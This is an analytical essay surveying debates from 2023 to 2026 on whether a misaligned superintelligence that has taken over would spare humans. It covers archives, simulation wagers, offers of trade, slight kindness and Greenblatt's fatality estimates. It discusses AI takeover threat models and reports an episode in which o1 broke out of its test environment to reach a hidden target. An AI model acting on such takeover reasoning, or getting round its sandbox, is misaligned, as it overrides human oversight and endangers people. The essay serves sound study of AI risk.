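In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people would be the best source of variety. They argue that a superintelligence could design artificial minds that are far more diverse than humans and need fewer resources to run. They note that a team of a human and a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. Chess has a narrow goal, so the example can't settle whether people would ever have an idea that no designed mind would. But Chakrabarti's argument works only if human originality is hard to imitate as well as valuable, and the letter gives little reason to think it would be hard to imitate.

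### An archive that weighs one kilogram

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has an archive of the valley's culture, with its recordings, family histories and recipes, stored in one kilogram of matter. At one gram per paperclip, the archive could become 1,000 paperclips. The machine keeps it only if

p × G > 1,000

where p is the probability that the information will prove useful and G is the number of extra paperclips it would then produce.

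The archive might pass this test. The machine might one day meet an alien civilisation, and knowing how a small community of living beings settles its quarrels could help it negotiate. If this would be worth a trillion paperclips but has only one chance in a hundred million of happening, the archive is worth 10,000 paperclips on average, so the machine keeps it even though it doesn't care about the culture it records.

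The AI would still prefer a smaller archive. If it can compress the same information into one gram, it gains 999 paperclips. It can also delete whatever it doesn't expect to need. If thirty families in the valley each have their own version of a folk tale, it might keep one version with a note on how such tales vary, and delete the others even if families had told them for two centuries.

Keeping people alive is much harder to justify than keeping their records. Turchin estimates that a person would need at least ten tonnes of material to live in a space habitat, so four hundred villagers would need at least 4,000 tonnes, enough to make four billion paperclips. Suppose the living villagers would reveal things the archive missed, worth another 5,000 paperclips. The AI would still get far more paperclips by using the material.

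| What the machine keeps | Paperclips given up | Expected paperclips gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, compressed to 1 gram | 1 | 10,000 | +9,999 |
| Archive, 1 kilogram | 1,000 | 10,000 | +9,000 |
| Villagers, in a 4,000-tonne habitat | 4,000,000,000 | 15,000 | about −4,000,000,000 |

The machine gets rid of the villagers even though they provide more information than the archive, because once it has the archive, it counts only what they would add. Different figures could reverse the result, but they would have to be very different, because keeping people takes far more matter than storing information about them. Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold all the data about humanity. Five milligrams is a two-hundredth of a paperclip, so a one-in-a-million chance of gaining more than 5,000 paperclips would justify keeping the data.

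Even the habitat is tiny compared with everything a superintelligence could reach. That may matter a great deal if the machine cares slightly about people, but a machine that cares only about paperclips has no reason to give up four billion of them just because it has many more.

This makes preserving records the easiest outcome to expect from an indifferent machine. A practical argument for keeping people alive has to identify something they can provide that an archive can't.

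### Being watched

An indifferent AI might keep people alive in case somebody is checking whether they are. Miller and his co-authors warn the AI that its makers may have hidden code in it that will harm it if it attacks people, and that an easy victory might be a trap. Armies have often pretended to retreat so that an overconfident enemy would chase them.

The machine might also be in a simulation. Bostrom had argued that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their own past, most minds that seem to live in that past are in simulations. Building on this idea, Nelson had promised that if people ever built a friendly superintelligence, he would ask it to simulate hostile AIs and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. A real AI about to destroy humanity would then have to consider whether it was one of the simulated ones.

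This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary sacrifice. A well-known weakness of such wagers is that one can just as easily imagine a reward for the opposite behavior. For example, the simulators might want to see whether the machine is ruthless enough to be useful. Beyman called the simulation argument religion aimed at machines, and suggested that the simulators might be AIs testing whether people would try to enslave their creations.

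Turchin replies that the possibilities don't cancel out. Killing everyone is irreversible, whereas a machine that spares people can usually still make itself safe from them, for example by building defences that no human weapon could damage. This gives the machine a good reason to delay killing people, but less reason to spare them forever, since it may eventually become confident that nobody is watching.

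The watchers' goals determine what they would protect. If they are testing for kindness, a machine that killed the villagers would fail even if it kept an excellent archive. If they are historians who want to see what people do next, the machine would do best to leave the villagers alone, because interference would spoil the history. In both cases, the machine would have a reason to favor living people over records, which it lacked in the paperclip calculation. But the machine would have to guess what the watchers wanted, and might conclude that they had no interest in people.

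The letters make a similar argument about reputation. A machine that spreads through space may meet powerful aliens or other AIs, which may be more willing to trust it if it treated its makers well. It couldn't simply kill humanity and grow replacements when visitors arrived. People have been sending radio signals into space for decades, and Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens who had received these signals might be able to tell survivors from copies.

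The machine may also face a threat from agents it creates. Signals between distant stars take years, so it can't supervise everything it builds there, and some of those agents might develop goals of their own. Sparing humanity could help establish a rule that agents don't destroy their creators. Such a rule would protect some living people, but not necessarily their freedom to run their own festivals.

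A machine has a practical reason to protect its reputation only if it expects to meet someone who cares about its past and can act on it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people, because they couldn't punish it for breaking it. Aliens might be able to, but Beyman expected most advanced aliens to be machines themselves, and some of those might have got rid of their own makers.

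### A machine that finds people interesting

At the launch of xAI in July 2023, Elon Musk said he planned to train its models to be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, and that he thought an AI with these motives would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He preferred this to programming a morality into the AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

A curious machine isn't indifferent to people in quite the way a paperclip maximiser is, because it may want to learn about them. It needn't wish them well, but Musk claims that its curiosity would protect them anyway.

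Musk has repeated this claim while becoming more doubtful that people could stay in control. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026, he said he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He argued that a machine trying to understand the universe would want to know "where will humanity go?" His latest statement came in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, aired on 20 October 2026. According to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he still considers truth-seeking and curiosity the most important principles for making AI safe. In his view, a curious AI would value human civilisation as a specimen of evolution and treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without trying to rule them.

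The reserve suggests the best version of Musk's argument. A biologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees live doesn't feed them or settle their fights, because she would then be studying the effects of her own interference. A machine curious about what the villagers would do next would have a similar reason to leave the valley alone. Their culture would stay interesting only as long as they kept changing it, so curiosity could favour free continuation over an archive or an open-air museum. The machine would still decide how large the reserve was and whether anyone could leave.

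Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, liked the spirit of xAI's plan but thought it would fail. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious machine might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

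The machine might also lose interest. Suppose it learns 100 units of new information from its first year of watching the valley and half as much in each year after that. However long it watches, it will never learn more than 200 units. If a year of watching must yield at least 10 units to be worthwhile, the machine stops after four years, because the fifth would bring only 6.25. A machine that wants novelty may eventually want something newer than people, such as the intelligent lizards Alexander suggests. Yudkowsky had feared the opposite problem, a mind without boredom that would repeat one good experience forever.

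Living cultures may not become more predictable at that rate, or at all. The grandchildren of the people in the valley might invent a religion or a new kind of music. But the machine could study such possibilities without the valley. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations, most of them too crude to capture much of a person. Later it would take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. The machine would keep the scans as records for at least a while, and any detailed simulations might be a form of managed survival.

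Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, adds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that if the machine wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to check is "nowhere". He also objects to Musk's comparisons. Musk says that humans are more interesting than rocks, and more interesting than robots because robots would all be the same. But a machine that found sameness dull could make its robots different from one another. And although the valley is more interesting than a gravel pit, the machine might be able to make something more interesting still from the same land, water and energy.

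Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* They also question whether the machine would have curiosity as a final goal. Curiosity is a feeling that makes people learn things that may prove useful. A machine could do the same useful learning without the feeling, just as a chess program wins without wanting to. It would then study the valley only while this helped with something else, and the calculation about the archive would apply. They think that even a machine that found humans the most fascinating things possible would probably produce a horrible outcome, because it would want people in whatever condition fascinated it most.

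*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient means of discovering truths. The AI would discover more by building a laboratory where those people live.

All of this assumes that developers could make an AI curious in the way they intended, which Alexander doubts. If they reward an AI whenever it acts curious, it might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons, but it may have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that goal by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate what it is trying to learn. If it judges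 how interesting something is by its complexity, it may prefer random noise, which is harder to predict than anything people do.

xAI has already had trouble giving its chatbot, Grok, the character it wanted. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, when the company instructed Grok not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. That shows how poorly developers could control a chatbot's behaviour in 2025. It doesn't show what a curious superintelligence would do with people, so the objections about lizards and laboratories have to stand without it.

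### Selling the record of Earth

Aliens might be interested in people even if the superintelligence was not. In the most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares know in which humanity lives on after a superintelligence takes over, the machine kills everyone but keeps records of them. Its probes spread out to collect energy from other stars and, far away, meet aliens defended by a superintelligence of their own. The aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital copies of humans for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether everyone had died.

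The possibility of such a sale gives even a paperclip maximiser a reason to keep an archive, perhaps a fuller one than it needs itself, since a buyer might want all thirty versions of the folk tale. But the buyer would decide what happened to the people in the archive. Aliens who collected curiosities might occasionally simulate one villager, while kinder ones might recreate the whole valley and let its people do as they liked. Kinder aliens might also have paid the machine to leave the original valley alone, if they could have made the offer in time.

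### An offer from people who succeeded

David Matolcsi's proposal tries to make such an offer in time. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, develops Nelson's idea into a trade. He asks readers to imagine that humanity solves the problem of alignment, spreads through space and becomes enormously rich. It then does the following:

1. It runs many simulations of civilisations that are about to build a superintelligence. They are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.
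2. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over.
3. If the AI leaves people alive and free, and changes its own code so that it will go on doing so for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that took over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets when it is in a simulation and gives up one, the Earth, when it isn't. It should spare them if

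10 × s > 1 × (1 − s)

which is true whenever s is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. By the time it had learned enough to be sure that its world was real, it would already have changed its code. Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser accepted a new goal in exchange for a heap of paperclips, and this machine would bind itself for much the same reason.

Matolcsi would reward some kinds of preservation more than others. He would give the AI ten planets if it left everyone alone, with deductions for anyone it killed while taking over. He would give it two if it permanently left only some human population alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds in a virtual world, provided that the uploads had experiences like those of living people. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that both the residents and the simulators approved of.

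Suppose it would cost the machine a thousandth of a planet to run the uploads. Its expected gain, in planets, would then be:

| Value of s | Leave people alone on Earth | Kill them and run uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | +0.10 |
| 20% | +1.20 | +0.40 |

With these figures, the machine chooses the uploads, which need few resources, unless it puts the chance that it is in a simulation above about 11%, in which case it leaves people on Earth. Matolcsi could lower that threshold by offering a larger reward for living people, enough to outweigh the advantage that compact copies usually have. He wants the next generation to grow up, have children and carry on improving the Earth, with the machine intervening only to stop people from wiping themselves out. People would be nearly free, although the machine would presumably prevent them from building another superintelligence.

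The main objection is that the people making the offer may be too rare to have the resources for it. In an exchange that Matolcsi quotes, Soares suggests that humanity's success might depend on 75 coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads. The chance of them all happening is about one in 4 × 10²². Survivors that rare would struggle to buy back even one star for those who failed, even if they offered everything they had. With better odds, they would need to give up far less. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, it has to compensate the machines in the 999 that failed for giving up one planet each. That takes just over 999 planets, or slightly more than one for every Earth it saves.

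Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than Soares's example implies. He would also count every civilisation roughly like ours, including those that took a different path two centuries ago, not just the futures still open to us. He first suggested that people could make up for poor odds by running more simulations. But one commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, and could run more of them if AIs win more often. Matolcsi came to agree that a machine that maximised expected paperclips would give one simulation offering ten million planets the same weight as a million simulations offering ten each. He would still run many, in case the machine didn't reason strictly in this way.

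The successful people would also have to want to honor the deal. Nothing anyone promises now can bind surviving descendants who have other plans for their planets. Matolcsi fears that even he might change his mind after a million comfortable years, which is why he wanted to commit himself in advance. Another commenter compared this to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep the promise if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of his fortune.

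## 2023 to 2025: whether a very small concern for humans would be enough

Matolcsi's rich adult can easily afford to keep his childhood promise, but nobody can force him to, so he will keep it only if he cares about it at least a little. A misaligned superintelligence might be in a similar position. Its makers could fail at nearly everything they attempted and still leave it with a faint preference for keeping people alive. The zeros in the paperclip maximiser's score would then become very small positive numbers. From 2023, several researchers argued about how small those numbers could be and still lead the AI to spare anyone.

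### Why a completely indifferent machine would kill people

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for readers who expected an indifferent AI to leave people alone because it had no reason to bother with them. He points out that living things store energy, and says from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. An AI could use that energy to launch its space probes sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away. As well as burning the biosphere, it might enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all the light, leaving the Earth to freeze.

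People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first machine to kill everyone than to watch everyone forever.

By Soares's figure, the biosphere holds about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in ten days. The Sun gives off that much in less than a thousandth of a second, so the extra energy would help mainly at the start, before the machine had many collectors in space. But an indifferent machine would take it anyway, just as the paperclip maximiser would clear a city for one extra paperclip.

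Some readers replied that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares answered that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. He agreed that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them, as long as it didn't prefer something else it could build from the same atoms. But he thought making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

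### What it would cost to spare them

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should use numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide what the AI did, so he thought Soares should ask whether an AI would have one. He added that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He estimated that a trillionth of all humanity's resources was about $100 a year.

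His figure is right. World output in 2023 was $105.69 trillion, according to International Monetary Fund data in Statistics Times' *World GDP* (2024), so a trillionth of it was about $106. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives a projection of $123.6 trillion for 2026. A trillionth of that would be about $124, or less than two millionths of a cent per person, and a billionth would be about $124,000.

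For a machine that plans to spread through space, the main cost of sparing people is delay. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by something closer to a month than a year. In the meantime, the expansion of the universe puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) describes the affectable universe, the philosopher Toby Ord's name for the region that something leaving today at the speed of light could still reach. Its radius is about 16.7 billion light years, and each year of delay shortens that by one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so for such a small change the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

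3 × (1 ÷ 16.7 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.6 billion

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) gives the yearly loss as about one part in five billion. At that rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, or about 17 trillionths, which is within Christiano's range.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Same share of world output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about half a trillionth | $68 |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths | $2,100 |
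| 1 year | 200 trillionths | $25,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000 trillionths (one billionth) | $124,000 |

A machine willing to give up a billionth of its resources could therefore wait five years, but one willing to give up only a trillionth could wait less than two days. Christiano thought it would probably need to wait a month. If he is right, people need the machine to care somewhat more than the smallest amount he mentions.

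The calculation assumes that the machine is patient, values distant galaxies as much as nearby ones, and has no rivals. Suppose that two evenly matched AIs each double their industrial capacity every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to that capacity. If one pauses for a month to keep people safe, it ends up with a third of everything instead of half, so it loses a sixth of the total rather than the 17 trillionths in the calculation.

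Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He also thought that a fairly weak AI might kill many people because it had no other reliable way to control them, and that some AIs might be impatient or want the Earth itself, perhaps as a giant data centre. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, not 99%. But he thought a very powerful AI that was securely in charge could guard against a human rebellion with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested that it could assign several superintelligent police to every person, using little energy compared with what the person's body uses.

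Soares doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner would have little need to hurry, and a small concern for people would be more likely to protect them.

### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) responded to a simpler argument. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development had claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to use. Yudkowsky replied that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for us would lose that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77.18. Arnault can easily afford that, but it doesn't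 mean he will give the money to anyone who asks, and Yudkowsky argued that the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence and the Earth's sunlight.

Some people hope that humanity could trade with a superintelligence for sunlight. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and exchanges 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45. But trade saves Freedonia only one hour, and if it could save more by seizing Sylvania's land, comparative advantage would be no reason for it to trade instead.

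Yudkowsky also argues that superintelligences won't be content with a modest amount of power. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret text. Yudkowsky thinks that training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent in this way, and that if a company's AI left to live in the woods with a solar panel, the company would build another AI. This is a reason to expect capable machines to use whatever helps them, but it doesn't show that they would have no concern for people. A persistent machine that cared slightly about us might also persist in acting on that concern.

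Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. He and Christiano agree that a machine with no concern for people would take the sunlight and that one with even a little concern could leave it, but they disagree about how likely the machine is to have any.

Yudkowsky also notes that a machine that wanted to keep people alive could do so even if the solar system were small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but the machine could still keep everyone alive on a small part of that sunlight and use the rest for itself. It could house people in sealed shelters, without preserving any rivers or forests.

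### One example of a kind mind

Later in 2023, Christiano and Soares argued about this under another of Soares's posts. Christiano defined kindness narrowly, as a willingness to spend some resources helping the weak agents one meets get what they want. He estimated that humanity spends much more than a millionth of its resources this way. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is therefore confident that it would be at least a million times less kind than people. Christiano thought this confidence should be hard to sustain, because humans are the only intelligent species we can examine and they show this kindness.

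An obvious reply is that human kindness is an accident. Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that might have led to it, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. Christiano thought the length of the list supported his own view, because if many unrelated features can each make a mind a little kinder, other minds will probably have some such features of their own. Developers also reward AIs for seeming kind and train them on the writing of people who are often kind. He found one counterargument fairly convincing. Evolution shaped human motives before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness regularly led to worse results in training, the AI would eventually lose it.

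One example can't tell us much about how common kindness is. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to put the chance of a slightly kind AI close to zero, but it gives little support for any particular higher figure. His own estimates have the same weakness, since his "50%" mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

### What counts as helping

Soares worried more about the content of the kindness than about its amount. He called the quality Christiano had defined "pseudokindness", because he thought the word "kindness" had too many unwanted associations. He argued that a machine could satisfy people's preferences in many ways, and he expected most of them to turn out badly. If a machine set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would choose wishes that left them alive and well. A machine trying to satisfy a baby's preferences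 would have to decide whether the baby should grow up, which the baby has no view about.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares extend the list. A machine that wanted people to get what they want might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the destruction of humanity. One that counted all living things almost equally might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that far outnumber us. Another might move everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, and the first people to master its workings could then rule the rest until the stars burned out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that gave a low weight to the whole of human morality would do something good with a small share of its resources, but an AI with only part of human morality might spend even a large share on something horrible.

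Soares also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he would rather spend the $5 on helping the fish develop into beings who understood friendship, a change they never asked for.

Christiano replied that most people don't help others so high-handedly, and that they would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated it. He thought that respect for other beings' independence would usually be enough to avoid killing them, even without a perfect theory of what was good for them. Another commenter added that someone who was afraid of harming an alien species could always leave it alone.

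Soares answered that creatures can agree to every step of a process and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The machine might offer the valley's four hundred speakers free translation earpieces, then better schools in a national language, then houses in the city. The families might gladly accept each offer, and thirty years later no child would speak the old language. A free community can lose its language the same way, so it isn't obvious that the machine has done anything wrong. Whether it has may depend on whether it was steering the families, and a superintelligence that knew how they would respond to each offer could hardly avoid steering them.

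The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would preserve existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand.

Others pointed out that a machine with many faint human-like preferences might have faint cruel ones too, such as a taste for watching its enemies suffer. One commenter who loathed factory farming said they would spend a large part of their own money to end it, but they didn't think having chickens would make a perfect world any better. A machine might likewise hate to see people suffer but have no objection to a future without them.

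### Pandas, parasites and people

People who hope for a slightly kind AI often compare it to a conservationist. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mainly expect an AI to have stranger desires than that. But they also argue that an AI with a drive to conserve like ours might not preserve people as they are. Humans work hard to save pandas but neglect the giant earwig. Some flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause extreme pain as they eat their way out. With better technology, many people would want to alter these flies so that the larvae at least numbed their hosts. Similarly, an AI might keep humanity but breed people who had no music or never felt lonely.

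Such changes could destroy a culture without killing anyone. If nobody in the valley could feel lonely, people there might go on singing their laments correctly for centuries but find them as puzzling as a stranger would. The machine would have changed what people could care about, which the managers of an open-air museum don't do.

Unlike flies, which can't argue with a conservationist, people could tell the machine in detail why they wanted to keep music and even loneliness. A machine that cared about what people wanted would then have a reason to let them keep these things, but one that cared about people the way a gardener cares about roses would treat what they said only as information about them. Christiano's case depends on the first kind of concern being fairly common. The examples from Yudkowsky and Soares show that many other kinds are possible, but they can't show which kinds training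 would tend to produce.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He guesses that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction and that, averaging over all the possibilities, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He calls the notes low-effort and speculative.

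He starts with deaths from industrial expansion, for example if the AIs' factories boil the oceans. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and at first a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. That gives

85% × 80% = 68%

as the chance that a small motive exists and saves most people. He then allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15% and raises the result to about 72%. A few AIs might not want rapid expansion at all, so he rounds the chance of avoiding mass death from this cause to about 75%.

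| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% |

Together these come to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, many of them during the takeover. That adds about 26 percentage points, for a total of roughly half.

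The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little. One reader of Redwood's blog agreed with the outline of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave only a 1% chance that training would leave the AI with a suitable preference, because developers who could manage that would probably have prevented the takeover. If we replace the 85% with 15% and keep Greenblatt's 15% chance of failure, a small motive saves most people in only about 13% of cases, and mass death from industrial expansion becomes the usual outcome.

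Greenblatt's 85% includes AIs that keep people alive out of kindness, but also AIs that do so because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. In the comments on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he said that perhaps 60% of his optimism came from such trades and 40% from the AIs' own preferences. He thought there was about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, apart from any reward, to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping people alive. He had also become more pessimistic about industrial expansion, and thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them.

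In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he had given a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then revised this to about 20% after more thought. He was being honest about how uncertain the guess is, but such a large change is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figures.

### Caring slightly and spending a small share

One commenter argued that caring slightly about people doesn't imply spending a small share of one's resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than devote 1% of the pantry to apples.

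Suppose, as in Bostrom's example, that the machine could reach a hundred billion galaxies. It would then lose about 1.7 of them by waiting a month. A machine that valued humanity as much as one galaxy wouldn't wait, because the loss would be greater than that, even though it would seem to care about us a great deal. A machine that always set aside a billionth of its resources for people could give up 100 galaxies for them, so it would readily wait.

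The absolute numbers are larger if the machine counts what it could put in those galaxies. Bostrom (2003), in *Utilitas*, cites an estimate that each century of delay in colonising our own supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives, or about 8 × 10⁴² a month. A machine that adds up such totals would still count the loss as large, even though it is giving up only a tiny share.

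Greenblatt answered that he had meant a machine that would give up the share. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, because even people who usually try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that a machine that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people who were already using some of it. His critics thought that spending in proportion to one's wealth was a human quirk that a superintelligence probably wouldn't share. This seems to me the hardest point for Christiano's side, since the resources needed to spare people look negligible only as a proportion of the machine's total.

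### Whether a small concern would last

A slightly kind machine might have successors that aren't kind. In the forum discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, one commenter thought that AIs would probably learn to coordinate well eventually, but left open how many generations of AIs might come first. Competition before then would probably wear away "minute slivers of caring". Christiano had argued that such small amounts of kindness hardly slow a machine down, so nothing would select against them. That is plausible for an AI securely in charge, but less so for the two AIs in the earlier example, where the one that paused for a month lost a sixth of everything.

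*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that at first need people to restore them after failures. People prefer to restore the AIs that treat them well, so good treatment helps an AI's lineage survive. This advantage weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves. Even if some concern for people persists, the amount that best helps AIs multiply may be too small to sustain a human population.

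In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that a small concern for humans would do much good during a takeover. He argues that people who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

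### Survival without control

Greenblatt estimates the odds that people survive, but a culture can end even if its people survive. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them into a very different person without their informed consent, so the people he counts as survivors would probably still have their music. But he also counts people as survivors if the AI destroys the biosphere and keeps them in shelters, or if it scans their brains with their consent and runs the copies.

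He guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Keeping people in shelters would fall somewhere in between. A machine with a very faint concern for people might therefore save the villagers but not their valley. They could still speak their language and tell their stories, but they would have no river to bless at their festival.

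Even the language's survival would depend on who lived with whom. If the machine assigned eight billion people at random to shelters of 10,000, each of the four hundred speakers would have only about one chance in 2,000 of sharing a shelter with another. The language would almost certainly die, even though everyone survived. A machine that collected people where they lived would probably keep neighbours together, but it might do so only because it was convenient, and separate them later if that became more convenient.

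Soares replied to Greenblatt on the forum that humans would at best become like zoo animals. Greenblatt agrees that people would lose control of the future, but that needn't mean confining them to a small space. He estimates that after a few decades an AI could give people a whole star and lose far less than it already had through the initial delay. The AI would presumably still stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Within that limit, the villagers might be free to change or abandon their festivals, which would be close to free continuation. But they could not enforce the arrangement if the AI stopped keeping to it.

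They would also need permission to have children. When Greenblatt gave his earlier odds under Soares's post, he didn't count an AI as killing people if it let everyone live out a normal lifespan, even if human civilisation then ended. In that case, the valley's language would die with its last speaker.

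## 2023 to 2026: what language models trained on human writing know and do

Estimates of a machine's kindness, such as Greenblatt's 85%, have little evidence behind them, because nobody has a superintelligence to examine. People can at least test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict missing or upcoming words in billions of documents, including novels, court judgments and recipes. They then train it towards particular behaviour, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Earlier writers hadn't expected this order. Bensinger, for example, described a seed AI that had to receive its goals before it knew what people valued. A language model can explain what people value while it is still weak enough for its developers to retrain it.

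The record a language model learns from is lopsided, though. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examined a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 by having it summarise laws, political speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries often changed the values in the texts, and one presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. A language with four hundred speakers and few written texts would hardly appear in the training data. The model would know the speakers' valley mainly from what outsiders had written about it.

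### Whether GPT-4 should have changed anyone's mind

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more hopeful. MIRI had warned for years that human values were too complicated to specify.

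Barnett granted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His argument was about value identification, a task he placed between understanding human values and caring about them. It requires producing an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. A machine that merely understands human values may not help with this, since it could lie or stay silent.

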